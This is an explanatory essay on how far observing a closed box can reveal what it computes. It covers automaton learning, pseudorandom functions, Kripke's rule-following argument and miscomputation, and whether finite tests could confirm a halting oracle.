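The record of a box is at least more informative than the list of examples in Shafer's game. If the answer to 3 is 6, it isn't 7, whereas a learner who sees only members of a set never finds out that a number is missing. Gold proved that no learner can identify every set from members alone if the collection of possible sets contains all the finite sets and at least one infinite set. Once the learner settles on the infinite set, no example will contradict that guess if the true set is a finite part of it. According to Johnson (2004), many people think this theorem expresses mathematically an argument that children need an innate ability to learn their language because they are seldom told which sentences are wrong. The owner of a closed box would be in a similar position if he recorded only the inputs that light the lamp.

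### Choosing experiments, with a teacher

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, a learning algorithm that identifies a finite automaton with far fewer experiments than Moore's bound. The learner can restart the box, enter any string of inputs and read the output. It can also propose a complete machine to a teacher, who either confirms that the machine is correct or supplies a string for which it gives the wrong output. The University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* describes a later version, in which the learner keeps one list with a string leading to each state it has found and another with strings that tell these states apart.

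A box has a lamp and two buttons, *a* and *b*. Pressing *b* switches the lamp on or off, and pressing *a* does nothing. The learner doesn't know what the buttons do. He starts with only the empty string on both lists, so he knows of one state and can tell states apart only by looking at the lamp.

| Buttons pressed after restarting | Lamp | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| none | dark | this is the starting state |
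| *a* | dark | *a* leads from the starting state back to itself |
| *b* | lit | *b* leads to a new state |
| *b*, *a* | lit | *a* leads from the new state back to itself |
| *b*, *b* | dark | *b* leads from the new state to the starting state |

He now knows where each button leads from each state, so he can propose a two-state machine. The machine is correct, but the five experiments don't prove that. A box whose lamp fails after three presses of *a* in a row would have given the same answers, and only the teacher's "yes" rules it out.

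With Turing's wheel, the learner's first proposal is wrong. Suppose the wheel starts two clicks before the position that lights the lamp. The lamp stays dark after either input, *go* or *hold*, so the learner finds a single state and proposes a machine whose lamp never lights. The teacher answers with *go, go*, which lights the lamp. The first *go* must therefore have led to a new state, since a second *go* lights the lamp from there but not from the starting state. The learner now checks the lamp twice in each experiment, once immediately and once after an extra *go*. He sees dark and dark for the starting state, dark and lit after *go*, and lit and dark after *go, go*, so there are at least three states. A few more experiments show that every other input leads to one of these three, and his second proposal is correct.

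When the teacher's string is long, the learner can find where his proposal goes wrong by repeatedly halving the string. If the smallest machine that behaves like the box has m states and there are s input symbols, he needs at most m proposals and m²(1 + s) experiments, plus about log₂ n experiments for each counterexample of length n. For the combination lock, this is about 540 experiments plus a few for each counterexample, instead of a million.

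Most of this saving comes from the teacher. The learner would first propose a lock that never opens, and the teacher would have to reply with a string that opens the real lock. A closed box has no such teacher, so its owner has to find a substitute.

An owner who knows the maximum number of states his box can have can check a proposed description of it. If two machines with m and n states behave differently, their outputs differ after some string of at most m + n − 2 symbols. So if the proposal has two states and the box has at most ten, testing all 2047 strings of up to ten presses of *a* and *b* shows whether the proposal is correct. Raising the maximum by one state roughly doubles the number of tests, so this is practical only for small machines.

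Another substitute is random testing. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, compares learning from a teacher who checks proposals with learning from random samples, where the aim is only to be approximately correct. If a proposal is wrong for more than 1% of inputs, the chance that it passes 459 random tests is less than 1%. This guarantee is useful for many purposes, but it helps little with a lock that has a million combinations, because "never opens" is wrong for only one of them and will almost certainly pass. The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Turing makes a similar point about induction in his 1950 paper when he remarks that most English children decide that everybody speaks English.

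Engineers use Angluin's algorithm despite these limits. In *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages* (2018), Fisman reports many applications, including the design and verification of systems, and says that these applications strain existing methods partly because they involve larger machines.

### Short programs that look random

Anyone who takes up Turing's challenge knows that the program is small. Turing measured storage in binary digits, so a program with 1000 units of storage is one of at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. Random testing quickly eliminates programs that are wrong for more than 1% of inputs. Each has less than a 99% chance of matching the box on one random input, and less than a 0.99⁶⁹⁵⁰⁰ chance of matching it on 69,500. Summed over all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs, the chance that any such program matches every reply is below 1%. At two seconds a reply, the tests would take less than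 39 hours. After that, any program of the right size that fits all the replies is very probably right for at least 99% of inputs. Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, state the general result that the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

So a thousand years is far more time than anyone needs to collect the information, but finding a program that fits is hard. The two-second limit avoids waiting for programs that run forever, but trying all the programs at a trillion a second would still take about 10²⁸¹ years. Elsewhere in the same paper, Turing criticizes the assumption that as soon as a mind has a fact, it also has all the consequences. He calls the assumption useful but says people too easily forget that it is false.

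Someone might still find a shortcut. But in *How to Construct Random Functions*, whose epigraph is Turing's challenge, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1986) showed that if one-way functions exist, there is no efficient shortcut for some families of short programs. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two primes is a standard candidate, because it takes a computer almost no time, while nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to recover the primes when they are large enough.

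Their functions turn one string of k binary digits into another. Choosing such a function completely at random means filling in a look-up table with 2ᵏ entries of k random digits each. They instead choose a secret key of k random digits, which determines the whole function. Anyone with the key can compute the function's values quickly. Such a family is *pseudorandom* if no efficient observer without the key can tell its members from completely random functions, even if the observer can ask for values at arguments of his choice.

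The construction uses a generator, which stretches k digits into 2k digits that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Such generators exist if one-way functions do. To find the value for an argument, the construction applies the generator to the key and keeps the left half of the result if the argument's first digit is 0, or the right half if it is 1. It then applies the generator to that half, uses the second digit to choose again, and continues to the last digit.

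Real keys are long, but three digits are enough to show the steps. Suppose the key is 110, the argument is 101, and the generator turns 110 into 011001. The argument's first digit is 1, so we keep the right half, 001. The generator turns this into 101110. The second digit is 0, so we keep the left half, 101. The generator turns this into 000111. The third digit is 1, so we keep the right half, and the value is 111. The possible choices form a tree with 2ᵏ branches at the bottom, but computing one value requires only k uses of the generator.

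The proof replaces the tree with a random one, level by level. In the first stage, only the key at the top is random and the generator produces everything below it, while in the last stage every string at the bottom is random. Since there are only k steps between them, an efficient observer who could tell the first stage from the last could also tell some pair of neighbouring stages apart. But neighbouring stages differ only in whether certain strings come from the generator or are random, so the observer could recognise the generator's output, which contradicts the assumption about the generator.

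Goldreich and colleagues also describe the result as an exam. An observer asks for as many of the function's values as he has time for, then names an input he hasn't tried. The examiner shows him the true value for that input and a random string, in random order. He can't pick out the true value noticeably more than half the time, even though recognising the right reply is easier than predicting it, which was Turing's challenge.

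People rely on this in practice to authenticate messages. Bogdanov and Rosen describe a sender and a receiver who share a key. The sender attaches the function's value for each message, and the receiver recomputes it to check. A forger who has seen the values for many earlier messages still has to predict the value for a new one, which is Turing's challenge with the message in place of the sixteen-figure number.

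The theorem makes the challenge precise but doesn't show that Turing's own program would have withstood it. It concerns keys chosen at random and how much harder an observer's task becomes as the keys get longer. Turing didn't explain in his paper how his program worked, and it may have had a weakness that someone with a modern computer would find. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, either. As Bogdanov and Rosen point out, pseudorandom functions exist only if P is not equal to NP, which means roughly that some problems whose answers are quick to check can't be solved quickly. A key is quick to check against a record of answers, so if P equalled NP, a key that fits the record would also be quick to find.

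Turing remarks that observing a machine does not normally show whether it has a random element, because the machine could make its choices from the digits of π instead. An observer who thought of π could check this and predict every choice. If the machine used a pseudorandom function with a secret key, no efficient check would work, so a small program could pass for an enormous look-up table filled in by tossing coins.

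### Preferring the simpler hypothesis

Most people who saw a box answer 1, 2 and 3 with 2, 4 and 6 would expect it to answer 4 with 8, because doubling is simpler than the other functions that fit those answers. We can choose between such functions by preferring the simplest, but that doesn't establish that prediction is possible.

Goldreich and colleagues compare the problem with prediction in physics, which may seem manageable if we know in advance that the laws are simple, can choose our experiments, and want only approximate laws. The observer in their setting has all three advantages. He knows that a short key determines the function, he chooses the arguments, and he only has to do slightly better than chance to pass the exam. If one-way functions exist, he still fails, so knowing that some simple hypothesis is true is not enough to find it.

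The calculation for Turing's box showed that 39 hours of testing were enough to trust any small program that fitted the answers, but it relied only on the number of small programs, so it doesn't justify preferring simple ones. It would work just as well for a list of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ very complicated functions, provided that someone drew up the list before the tests and the box's function was on it. Short descriptions are a convenient way to keep the list small, because there are few of them, but the calculation gives no reason to think that the true function has a short description.

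Identification in the limit doesn't give a reason to prefer simpler functions either. A learner who goes through a list of functions will eventually reach the right one, whether the list runs from simplest to most complicated or in any other order.

How simple a rule is also depends on the language used to describe it. Suppose "to quibble" a number means to double it if it is at most a million and triple it otherwise. Doubling is simpler to describe in English, but in a language where quibbling is basic, doubling means quibbling a number and then, if the original number was over a million, taking two thirds of the result. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same point in 1955 with invented colour words. Ray Solomonoff's formal preference for short programs also requires choosing a programming language.

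A better reason to expect a short program comes from how people make boxes. Engineers build doublers because people want to double numbers and have little use for a quibbler. Storage costs money, especially in 1950, so a cheap box that answers quickly probably doesn't contain a table with 10¹⁶ entries. These are good reasons, but they depend on facts about engineers and their materials, so they would not help with a box of unknown origin. Such facts can even count against the obvious hypothesis. For example, a locksmith designs a lock to behave, for almost everyone who tries it, like a simpler device that never opens.

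## Can a finite machine that sometimes fails compute a function with infinitely many values?

Suppose the owner of a box knows how it would respond to every input it can take, at every point until its parts fail. He may still not know which function it computes, because functions such as addition have infinitely many values and the box can produce only finitely many.

An 8-bit adder is a circuit that takes two numbers from 0 to 255, each written as eight binary digits, and returns eight binary digits. Given 200 and 100, it returns 44. The full sum is

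11001000 + 01100100 = 100101100

which has nine digits. The circuit has only eight places for its answer, so it drops the leading 1, which stands for 256, and leaves 44.

We could say that the circuit is adding and has run out of room, or that it is correctly adding modulo 256. Adding modulo 256 means counting round a dial with 256 positions, much as four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, the circuit is right for 32,896 if it is adding, and for all of them if it is adding modulo 256. Both descriptions predict the same output for every pair, so no test favours either. Programmers use both, because an answer of 44 is a mistake when totalling a bill but correct when turning a dial with 256 steps.

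Taken literally, the input-output criterion fits addition modulo 256 better than ordinary addition, because ordinary addition is also defined for pairs such as 300 and 5, which the circuit can't receive. But by the same reasoning no calculator has ever added, since every calculator limits the length of the numbers it can take.

### Kripke's argument

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised a more general form of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now answers "68 + 57" with 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* defines as follows:

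x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If the sceptic is right, the answer that fits the person's past use of the word is 5. The sceptic assumes the person knows everything he has ever said, done and thought, and asks which of these facts makes it true that he meant addition.

The person's dispositions don't single out addition, even if he was disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Dispositions are finite too, because some numbers are so long that he would die before he finished reading them. A function that agrees with addition for every pair he could deal with, and gives 5 for all others, fits his dispositions just as well as addition does.

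In the book, Kripke presents the argument "almost like an attorney" (quoted in Reinikainen 2024, *Kripke against Kripkenstein*) and says he is not speaking for himself. He did speak for himself in a 1984 lecture about machines, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains from a transcript. The lecture criticises functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its role in a system, as with the states of a computer program. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers below some limit N and zero otherwise. If N is greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, every answer a multiplying machine ever gives is also right for nultiplication.

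Kripke's argument depends on the difference between a program and the hardware that runs it. He thought "Turing machine" was a misleading name and that we should say "Turing program", because Turing defined something abstract. A program for multiplication fixes the product of every pair of numbers, and it can't jam or overheat as a physical multiplier can. We could try to connect the two by saying that the physical machine computes the function whose values it *would* give if it never malfunctioned.

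Kripke's main objection is that this assumes what it is meant to establish. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so to identify a malfunction we must already know which program the machine is supposed to run. Suppose one calculator answers 68 + 57 with 125 and another answers with 5. The second is faulty if they are supposed to add, but the first is faulty if they are supposed to quadd. As Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, points out, if the program is odd enough, a stuck gear is working properly and a gear that turns freely is the fault. Whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on its program, so a complete physical description of the two calculators wouldn't tell us which of them is broken.

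The philosopher Jeff Buechner, who has developed the argument at length, warns in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?* (2018) that we may never know exactly what computers are unless someone solves the problem. This seems too pessimistic, because people who repair calculators have a good standard for telling which ones are broken. Kripke has shown that this standard must come from something other than the calculator's physics.

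### Settling for finite automata

We could give up the idea that real machines compute functions with infinitely many values. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory stores about 137 billion bits, so its memory can be in about 2 to the power of 137 billion states. That number is finite, which makes the laptop a finite automaton. People can add memory to a computer, but not indefinitely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. On this view the 8-bit adder computes a table with 65,536 entries, and there is no further question about whether it is "really" adding.

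Turing's theorem about what no machine can decide would then no longer apply directly to real computers. If a machine has n states and receives no new input, it either stops within n steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself forever. A general method therefore exists for determining whether a program on a given laptop will ever stop, but using it would take longer than a human lifetime.

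Still, a finite automaton can compute some functions with infinitely many values. In his lecture, Kripke explained that finite automata can add but can't multiply. Suppose a machine receives two binary numbers one column at a time, starting from the right. To add them, it needs to remember only whether to carry a 1, so two states are enough. To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01), it takes 1 and 1, prints 0 and carries 1. It then takes 1 and 0 with the carry, prints 0 and carries 1 again. Finally it prints the carried 1, which gives 100, or 4. The same two states work for numbers of any length, as long as somebody keeps supplying digits and collecting the output.

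Multiplication requires more memory as the numbers get longer. Suppose a machine with k states, working from right to left, has to multiply a 1 followed by n zeros by itself, where n is greater than k. The product is a 1 followed by 2n zeros. After the machine has read the two leading 1s, it receives only 0s, and it must print n − 1 more zeros before it prints the final 1. But it has fewer than n states, so it returns to an earlier state before it reaches the 1, and then repeats the same steps, printing zeros forever. A person multiplying in his head has the same limit. Turing's clerk avoids it by writing on an unlimited supply of paper.

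The two-state adder therefore has enough memory to add any two numbers, but it will still wear out. At a billion columns a second, it would get through about 3 × 10¹⁷ columns in ten years, so it could not finish adding longer numbers in that time. A stray electric charge might also erase a carry halfway through a sum. Even a two-state automaton is an abstract object that no device matches perfectly, and we can call the lost carry an error only if we know which automaton the device is supposed to be. Describing devices as finite automata deals with the limit on memory but not with Kripke's point about malfunction.

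This reply does apply to systems that nobody designed. A group of neurons with finitely many distinguishable states has some table of responses. But the table includes whatever the neurons actually do, so we can't use it to identify any of their responses as a mistake.

### Idealising the machine

Physicists often describe a pendulum as if it had no friction, and we could similarly describe an adder as if it never wore out. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a very small addition to the standard account of computing lets it avoid Kripke's criticism without becoming circular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stabler requires the steps of the physical process to follow from laws of nature, not merely happen to match the steps of the computation.

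Eight such laws cover everything the two-state adder does, because it can receive only four combinations of digits, each with or without a carry. One law might be that two 1s without a carry produce a 0 and a carry, as long as the voltage stays within certain limits and the parts keep their present properties. None of the eight laws mentions addition, but together they determine the answer for numbers of any length. They also exclude quaddition, because a machine that quadded would need some way to detect that a number had reached 57.

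Kripke considered idealising people in this way and thought it was hopeless. To deal with very long numbers, a person would need a far larger brain and a far longer life, and nobody knows what he would then do. He might go mad, or start quadding. This objection is good for people but weaker for the two-state adder, which needs only more time and parts that don't wear out. The 8-bit adder is a harder case. It would return 300 if we gave it a ninth place for its answer, but we would add that place only if we already thought the adder was short of room. Someone who considers it a complete dial with 256 positions has no reason to extend it.

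We must also decide which conditions to ignore. The laws of nature apply equally to an overheated adder and a cool one. If we count only the cool one's behaviour as showing what the machine computes, because the cool one adds, we are again assuming that the machine computes addition.

Idealisation doesn't help with faults that were there from the start. In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, Piccinini gives the example of Intel's Pentium processor, which the company had to recall because a bug in its arithmetic unit made it divide certain rare pairs of numbers slightly wrongly. Nothing in the chip had worn out, so an ideal Pentium that lasted forever would go on giving the same wrong answers. If a machine computes whatever its idealised dispositions produce, then the chip made no errors, because it was correctly computing a function that differs slightly from division.

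Idealised laws don't depend on a designer, so they can apply to a brain or a cell as easily as to a calculator. A biologist could use them to say what a circuit of neurons would go on to do if nothing disturbed it. But if the circuit had a built-in quirk like the Pentium's, the biologist couldn't use the laws to justify calling the quirk an error.

### Asking the designer

Intel's engineers meant the chip to divide, so by their standard it was faulty. The designer's intention also seems to settle what the 8-bit adder computes. If its manual says that it adds modulo 256, then 44 is correct. For most practical purposes, the designer's intention is enough. We rarely notice Kripke's problem because almost every computer we use was made by people who had a purpose for it.

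But a designer can give the adder only one standard at a time, and its users may have others. Suppose an engineer designs it to turn a dial and a shopkeeper uses it to total bills. Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, allows that a device may be subject to conflicting norms, so it can miscompute by one but not by another. The answer 44 would then be right for the engineer and wrong for the shopkeeper. This seems a fair description, though it means the adder alone doesn't determine which answer is right.

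Kripke's sceptic would also ask what makes it true that the engineer meant addition and not quaddition, since she too has considered only finitely many cases. Reinikainen argues that Kripke was inclined to think that meaning addition is a basic state of mind that can't be explained in terms of anything else. If that view is right, the engineer can give her machine a definite function, but only because she has a state of mind that the machine lacks.

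An object that fell from the sky would have no known designer to consult, and the same is true of a brain. Burgess points out that no human could have designed the first brain, because a designer needs a brain. Even if a god designed it, we would still need to know what the god intended.

### What the mechanism is for

On the mechanistic account of Piccinini and others, a computer and each of its parts have functions to perform, and these functions set the standard for correct computation. The computer turns strings of digits into other strings by a rule that depends on the differences between digits, not on what they are made of. If a part fails to perform its function, the computer may *miscompute*, or compute wrongly.

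Piccinini says that other accounts of computation have trouble with miscomputation. If a system computes whenever some mathematical description fits it, then it can never miscompute, because some description will fit whatever it does. This is a real gap in those accounts, since engineers work hard to avoid such errors. Piccinini distinguishes five kinds of miscomputation, any of which could lead to the answer 44.

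| Standard that the answer violates | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| what the designer intended | she wanted totals up to 510 but forgot to include a ninth output wire |
| the blueprint | the blueprint includes the wire, but the factory left it out |
| the machine as built | the wire was there but has come loose |
| correct programming | a programmer chose 8-bit addition for a job that needed 16 bits |
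| correct use | a user entered 200 and 100, although the manual forbids totals over 255 |

In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) argues that none of these is a case of computing wrongly. When the designer, the factory, the programmer or the user makes a mistake, the machine still does exactly what its structure and instructions determine. Dewhurst thinks the same is true when a part changes. If an AND gate becomes so sensitive that a single high input produces a high output, it is broken as an AND gate, but it now computes OR correctly. On this view, the answer to Kripke's question about what a machine is supposed to compute doesn't affect what it does compute.

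Tucker thinks we need to ask both what a device computes and what it *should* compute. In his view, the first depends only on the device, while the second depends on something outside it, such as a designer, its evolutionary history or a larger system that contains it. The altered gate computes OR and should compute AND, so it miscomputes. If it gave no output, it wouldn't be miscomputing, because it wouldn't be computing at all. Tucker adds that Piccinini, who defines computation by what the parts are supposed to do, has trouble saying what a broken machine *is* computing. Tucker and Dewhurst would agree about every voltage in the gate, so their dispute is partly about a word. But Tucker's way of speaking is more useful, because it lets an engineer describe both what the gate does and what is wrong with it.

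The mechanistic account explains malfunctions, such as a loose wire, better than it explains how a finite machine can compute a function with infinitely many values. According to Tucker, Piccinini holds that users and designers can give a device the function of computing something only if that device, or a properly working one of the same kind, can compute it. An 8-bit adder can't return 300 even when it works properly. So its function can't be to add all whole numbers, though it could be to add modulo 256, or to add numbers whose total is at most 255. The two-state adder is a better candidate for addition because its design doesn't limit the length of the numbers.

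When asked how miscomputation differed from Kripke's problem, Piccinini replied that Kripke was talking about people who follow rules, whereas miscomputation concerns brains and artificial computers, but that the connection was worth exploring. The connection seems closer than he suggested, since Kripke's lecture is about machines, and in it Kripke asks where the standard for a malfunction comes from.

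### Systems that nobody designed

For a heart or a brain, Piccinini's standard has to come from nature. Coelho Mollo notes in *Against computational perspectivalism* that purposes in nature are crucial to Piccinini's version of the account. On this view, the purpose of an organism's part is to do whatever regularly helps the organism survive. If a brain circuit helps an animal by computing one function and an injury makes it compute another, the circuit miscomputes, even though nobody designed it.

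Burgess doubts that evolution can supply purposes at all. He says a follower of Darwin can tell us that the heart pumps blood, but not that pumping blood is what it is *for*. Even if evolution does supply purposes, they may not be specific enough. As Feser reports, Buechner argues that for any program natural selection might have given us, another would have been equally good for survival. An animal might add up the berries on two bushes, though its ancestors never met more than a thousand berries at once. If the animal is injured and treats five berries and seven berries as eleven, natural selection gives us a reason to call that an error, but no reason to say that its brain has the function of adding rather than of computing something that differs from addition above a million.

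Feser proposes that nature contains purposes of its own, as Aristotle thought, and that these could determine which program a brain runs. He admits that this requires abandoning the materialist view of matter, which most people who compare the brain to a computer want to keep.

Followers of the philosopher David Lewis have suggested a solution that doesn't require purposes. They think some distinctions are more natural than others, regardless of what anyone thinks about them. Burgess compares this to a crystal that splits along a plane when a jeweller taps a small part of its surface. In the same way, a brain's finitely many answers might be enough to pick out addition, because addition is more natural than the odd functions that also fit those answers. Burgess finds this hard to believe. Even if it is true, it would not settle what the 8-bit adder computes, because addition modulo 256 is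 a natural function too.

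## Could observation show that a box does what no Turing machine can?

Addition, quaddition and addition modulo 256 are all Turing-computable, so an owner who can't tell which of them his box computes has no reason to think it can do more than a Turing machine. Suppose, though, that the seller claims the box solves the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. The owner can question the box for as long as he likes, but he will only ever have finitely many answers, and he can't look inside.

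### Turing's oracle

Turing introduced devices of this kind in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), though only as a theoretical tool. He imagined "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems", called it an oracle, and said of its nature only that it "cannot be a machine". He then described machines that consult it. Each has an ordinary finite table, except that one special m-configuration has no line. When the machine enters that m-configuration with a question on its tape, the oracle's answer determines which of two m-configurations comes next.

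Turing's own oracle answered questions as hard as whether a machine is circle-free. A halting oracle answers an easier kind of question, whether a given program ever stops.

The proof that the halting problem is unsolvable doesn't rule out such a device. It derives a contradiction by applying a supposed solver to itself, which is possible only if the solver is one of the programs it has to judge. *Hypercomputation* (2012) explains that a machine of one class can solve the halting problem for a different class without contradiction, though not for its own. Turing had already shown that his oracle machines can't answer the corresponding question about themselves. In *The Diagonal Method and Hypercomputation*, Ord and Kieu agree that a design would be inconsistent if it could carry out the diagonal argument on itself, but argue that serious proposals for hypercomputers don't have this flaw.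 Logic therefore doesn't settle the seller's claim, so the owner has to look for evidence.

### Dai's sealed boxes

In 1958 Martin Davis asked how we could rule out that extraterrestrial visitors might some day bring us a device that computes a non-computable function. Wei Dai developed a similar idea in a message to an internet mailing list, *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai 2005). In his story, an advanced civilisation tells us that some laws of physics are not computable and offers to sell us black boxes that each answer one halting question per hour. It provides a free sample, but nobody may open the boxes. Our best scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong.

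Many people are now ready to buy, but the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. Its designers gave it a theory of induction in which every hypothesis is a computer program. No program is a halting oracle, so before the tests it assigned zero probability to the box being one. Evidence changes a probability by multiplying it, so the probability stays at zero however many tests the box passes. The AI concludes that the sample's correct answers must be due to chance.

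Dai thinks that people would not reason like this, and that the theory therefore fails to capture what we mean by induction. Whether he is right depends on what the scientists could have found out.

### Which answers can anyone check?

There are four cases.

| The program | The box's answer | How the owner could find out |
|---|---|---|
| halts | "halts" | run the program until it stops, which confirms the answer |
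| halts | "never halts" | run the program until it stops, which refutes the answer |
| never halts | "never halts" | only a proof can confirm the answer |
| never halts | "halts" | only a proof can refute the answer |

The first two cases can take a very long time, though they look easy. Among five-state Turing machines with two symbols that halt on a blank tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can run in seconds. Some six-state machines halt only after so many steps that we can't write the number in ordinary notation. No Turing machine can compute, for every program, how long to wait before concluding that the program will never halt, because a machine that could do this would solve the halting problem by running each program for that long.

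The last two cases need a proof. Consider a program that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a precise limit on how irregularly the prime numbers occur. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the hypothesis is true exactly if every whole number n above 1 satisfies

σ(n) < H + e^H ln H

where σ(n) is the sum of n's divisors and H is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so 12 passes narrowly. A program can test 2, 3, 4 and so on, and stop at the first number that fails. Such programs can be short. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, report that on one universal computer a program of 7780 binary digits would be enough to decide the hypothesis.

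If Dai's scientists had asked the sample box about this program in 2005, "never halts" would have been the right answer, but nobody could have confirmed it. Running the program would only have produced more numbers that pass. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, confirmed the answer by releasing a proof of the hypothesis. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checkers.

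A genuine oracle could also help its owner write a proof. Suppose there is a proof, 10,000 binary digits long, that some program never halts. The owner writes a second program that searches all the 10,000-digit strings beginning with 0, stops if it finds such a proof, and otherwise loops forever. He asks the box whether this second program halts. If the answer is yes, he writes 0 as the first digit, and if not, 1. He then finds each remaining digit in the same way. At one question an hour, the whole proof takes about fourteen months, and he can check it without trusting the box. The method is too slow for much longer proofs. Even at 100 binary digits a line, Alpöge's proof would take nearly 200,000 years.

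In any reliable system of axioms, some programs that never halt cannot be proved never to halt. Otherwise, a Turing machine could solve the halting problem by running each program while searching for a proof that it never halts. Leitsch and colleagues conclude that a hypercomputer's verification of non-halting would in general have to lie outside every computational proof system.

Whenever the box's owner can confirm an answer, an ordinary machine could have found that answer too, by running the same program or searching for the same proof.

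### A table for every finite record

A Turing machine with a look-up table could have given all the correct answers the box has given, however many there are, even if nobody knows how to fill in the table. The online discussion *from the weird math questions department* makes a similar argument about any testing procedure. Suppose a box passes as genuine after finitely many questions, and the longest program in those questions has N digits. A fake that is right about every program of up to N digits and wrong about longer ones would also pass.

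Turing made the same point in 1936 about the sequence that records which machines are circle-free. He wrote on page 253 that any given number of its figures might be calculable, "but not by a uniform process". The seller claims that one box answers every halting question, but a finite record can cover only finitely many of them.

The objection is correct, but it applies equally to a box that doubles numbers, since finitely many answers can't identify a single computable function either. Ord (2002) replies in *Hypercomputation* that in both cases our confidence in a machine has to come from a physical theory of how it works. The boxes still differ in that the doubler's answers have a simple computable explanation, whereas any computable explanation of the halting box's answers has to account for its success in some less obvious way. How plausible such an explanation is depends on the box's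 size and how quickly it answers.

### Large tables and slow programs

There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs with up to 100 binary digits. A table that stored the answer for each one in a single silicon atom would weigh about 118 tonnes, so a box that one person can lift doesn't contain such a table.

But the makers of a fake could store much less. Suppose they know that exactly three of the first eight programs halt. They can store the number 3 instead of eight separate answers. The fake then runs all eight programs side by side, and once three have stopped, the other five are certain never to halt. For all programs of up to 100 binary digits, the number that halt fits in 101 binary digits. However, the fake can't answer "never halts" until the slowest of the halting programs has stopped, which may take longer than the owner's lifetime.

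A fake therefore could not be both small and fast. A message about hypercomputation on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list makes the same point with a different piece of information. Knowing which halting machine with fewer than n states runs longest is enough to settle every halting question about machines with fewer than n states, but answering efficiently probably requires a table whose size grows exponentially with n.

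These figures assume that the fake has to be right about every program, but it only has to be right about the ones the scientists choose. Many programs stop at once or loop in an obvious way, so a simple fake could run each program for an hour and answer "never halts" if it hadn't stopped. To expose this fake, the scientists need hard questions whose answers they already know. Leitsch and colleagues suggest preparing a set of them, with proofs, and comparing the box's response times with the difficulty of the proofs. If the box took no longer on questions with harder proofs, they say, it would at least behave differently from a machine that searches for proofs.

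If a sceptic names a program F that he thinks the box is running, the owner can test this with one question. As in the proof that the halting problem is unsolvable, the owner writes a program that does the opposite of whatever F predicts about it, then asks the box whether that program halts. F gets the answer wrong and a genuine oracle gets it right, so their answers differ. The owner can rule out any such program F this way if he has time to run it, but infinitely many other programs will remain.

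Two days later, Hal Finney replied to Dai that he doubted the scientists could get strong evidence. If they gave the box a problem that people had already solved, a correct answer might only show that it contained a more powerful computer than ours. If they gave it an unsolved problem whose answer they could check quickly, the problem was in the class called NP. The visitors might have discovered that P equals NP and put a fast method for all such problems in the box. Finney found this much easier to believe than a real oracle. He added that a box that solved every problem we gave it would probably be worth the money anyway.

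Physics partly counters this suspicion. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A one-kilogram box can therefore perform at most about 2 × 10⁵⁴ operations for each hourly answer, so it cannot be running an ordinary program that needs more. But this limit comes from the physics that the visitors say is incomplete, so someone who doubts that the box is an oracle can still suppose that it is a computer faster than our theories allow.

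### Predicting the box without believing in it

Dai's guardian uses a theory of induction that the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The theory treats everything an observer sees as one long string of binary digits. Imagine choosing a program for a universal machine by tossing a coin for each digit. *Solomonoff's prior* for a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the machine's output then begins with x. A particular program of ℓ digits comes up with probability 2^−ℓ, so if such a program prints x,

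M(x) ≥ 2^−ℓ.

Strings with short programs are therefore more probable. To predict the next digit after x, the reasoner compares M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1.

No program prints the whole sequence of halting answers, so the theory has no hypothesis on which the box is always right. The theory still predicts a genuine oracle's answers very well.

Suppose the box answers questions about the first n programs on a list, in order. A table of the answers has n digits, but a program can print them all from the number that halt, as in the example with eight programs. That number takes about log₂ n digits, and the program also needs a few digits to specify how large n is and a fixed number for the instructions. The Latvian mathematician Jānis Bārzdiņš proved in 1968 that, if n is known, log₂ n digits plus a constant are enough for every problem in which a machine can eventually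 confirm each "yes". He also proved that some of these problems need about that many.

M therefore gives the first n answers a probability of roughly 1/n, reduced by a constant factor and a little more, while coin tossing gives them 1/2ⁿ. Each time the reasoner gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole record falls by at least half. This can happen only about log₂ n times, plus the allowance for the rest of the program. For the first million answers, the limit is 20 or 30 times plus a constant that depends on the programming language, and doubling the length of the record adds about one more.

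Dai's guardian should therefore, by its own theory, expect more correct answers rather than call them pure chance. It never settles on one explanation, because a program that contains the right number for the first million questions lacks the number for the next million, and a slightly longer program has to replace it.

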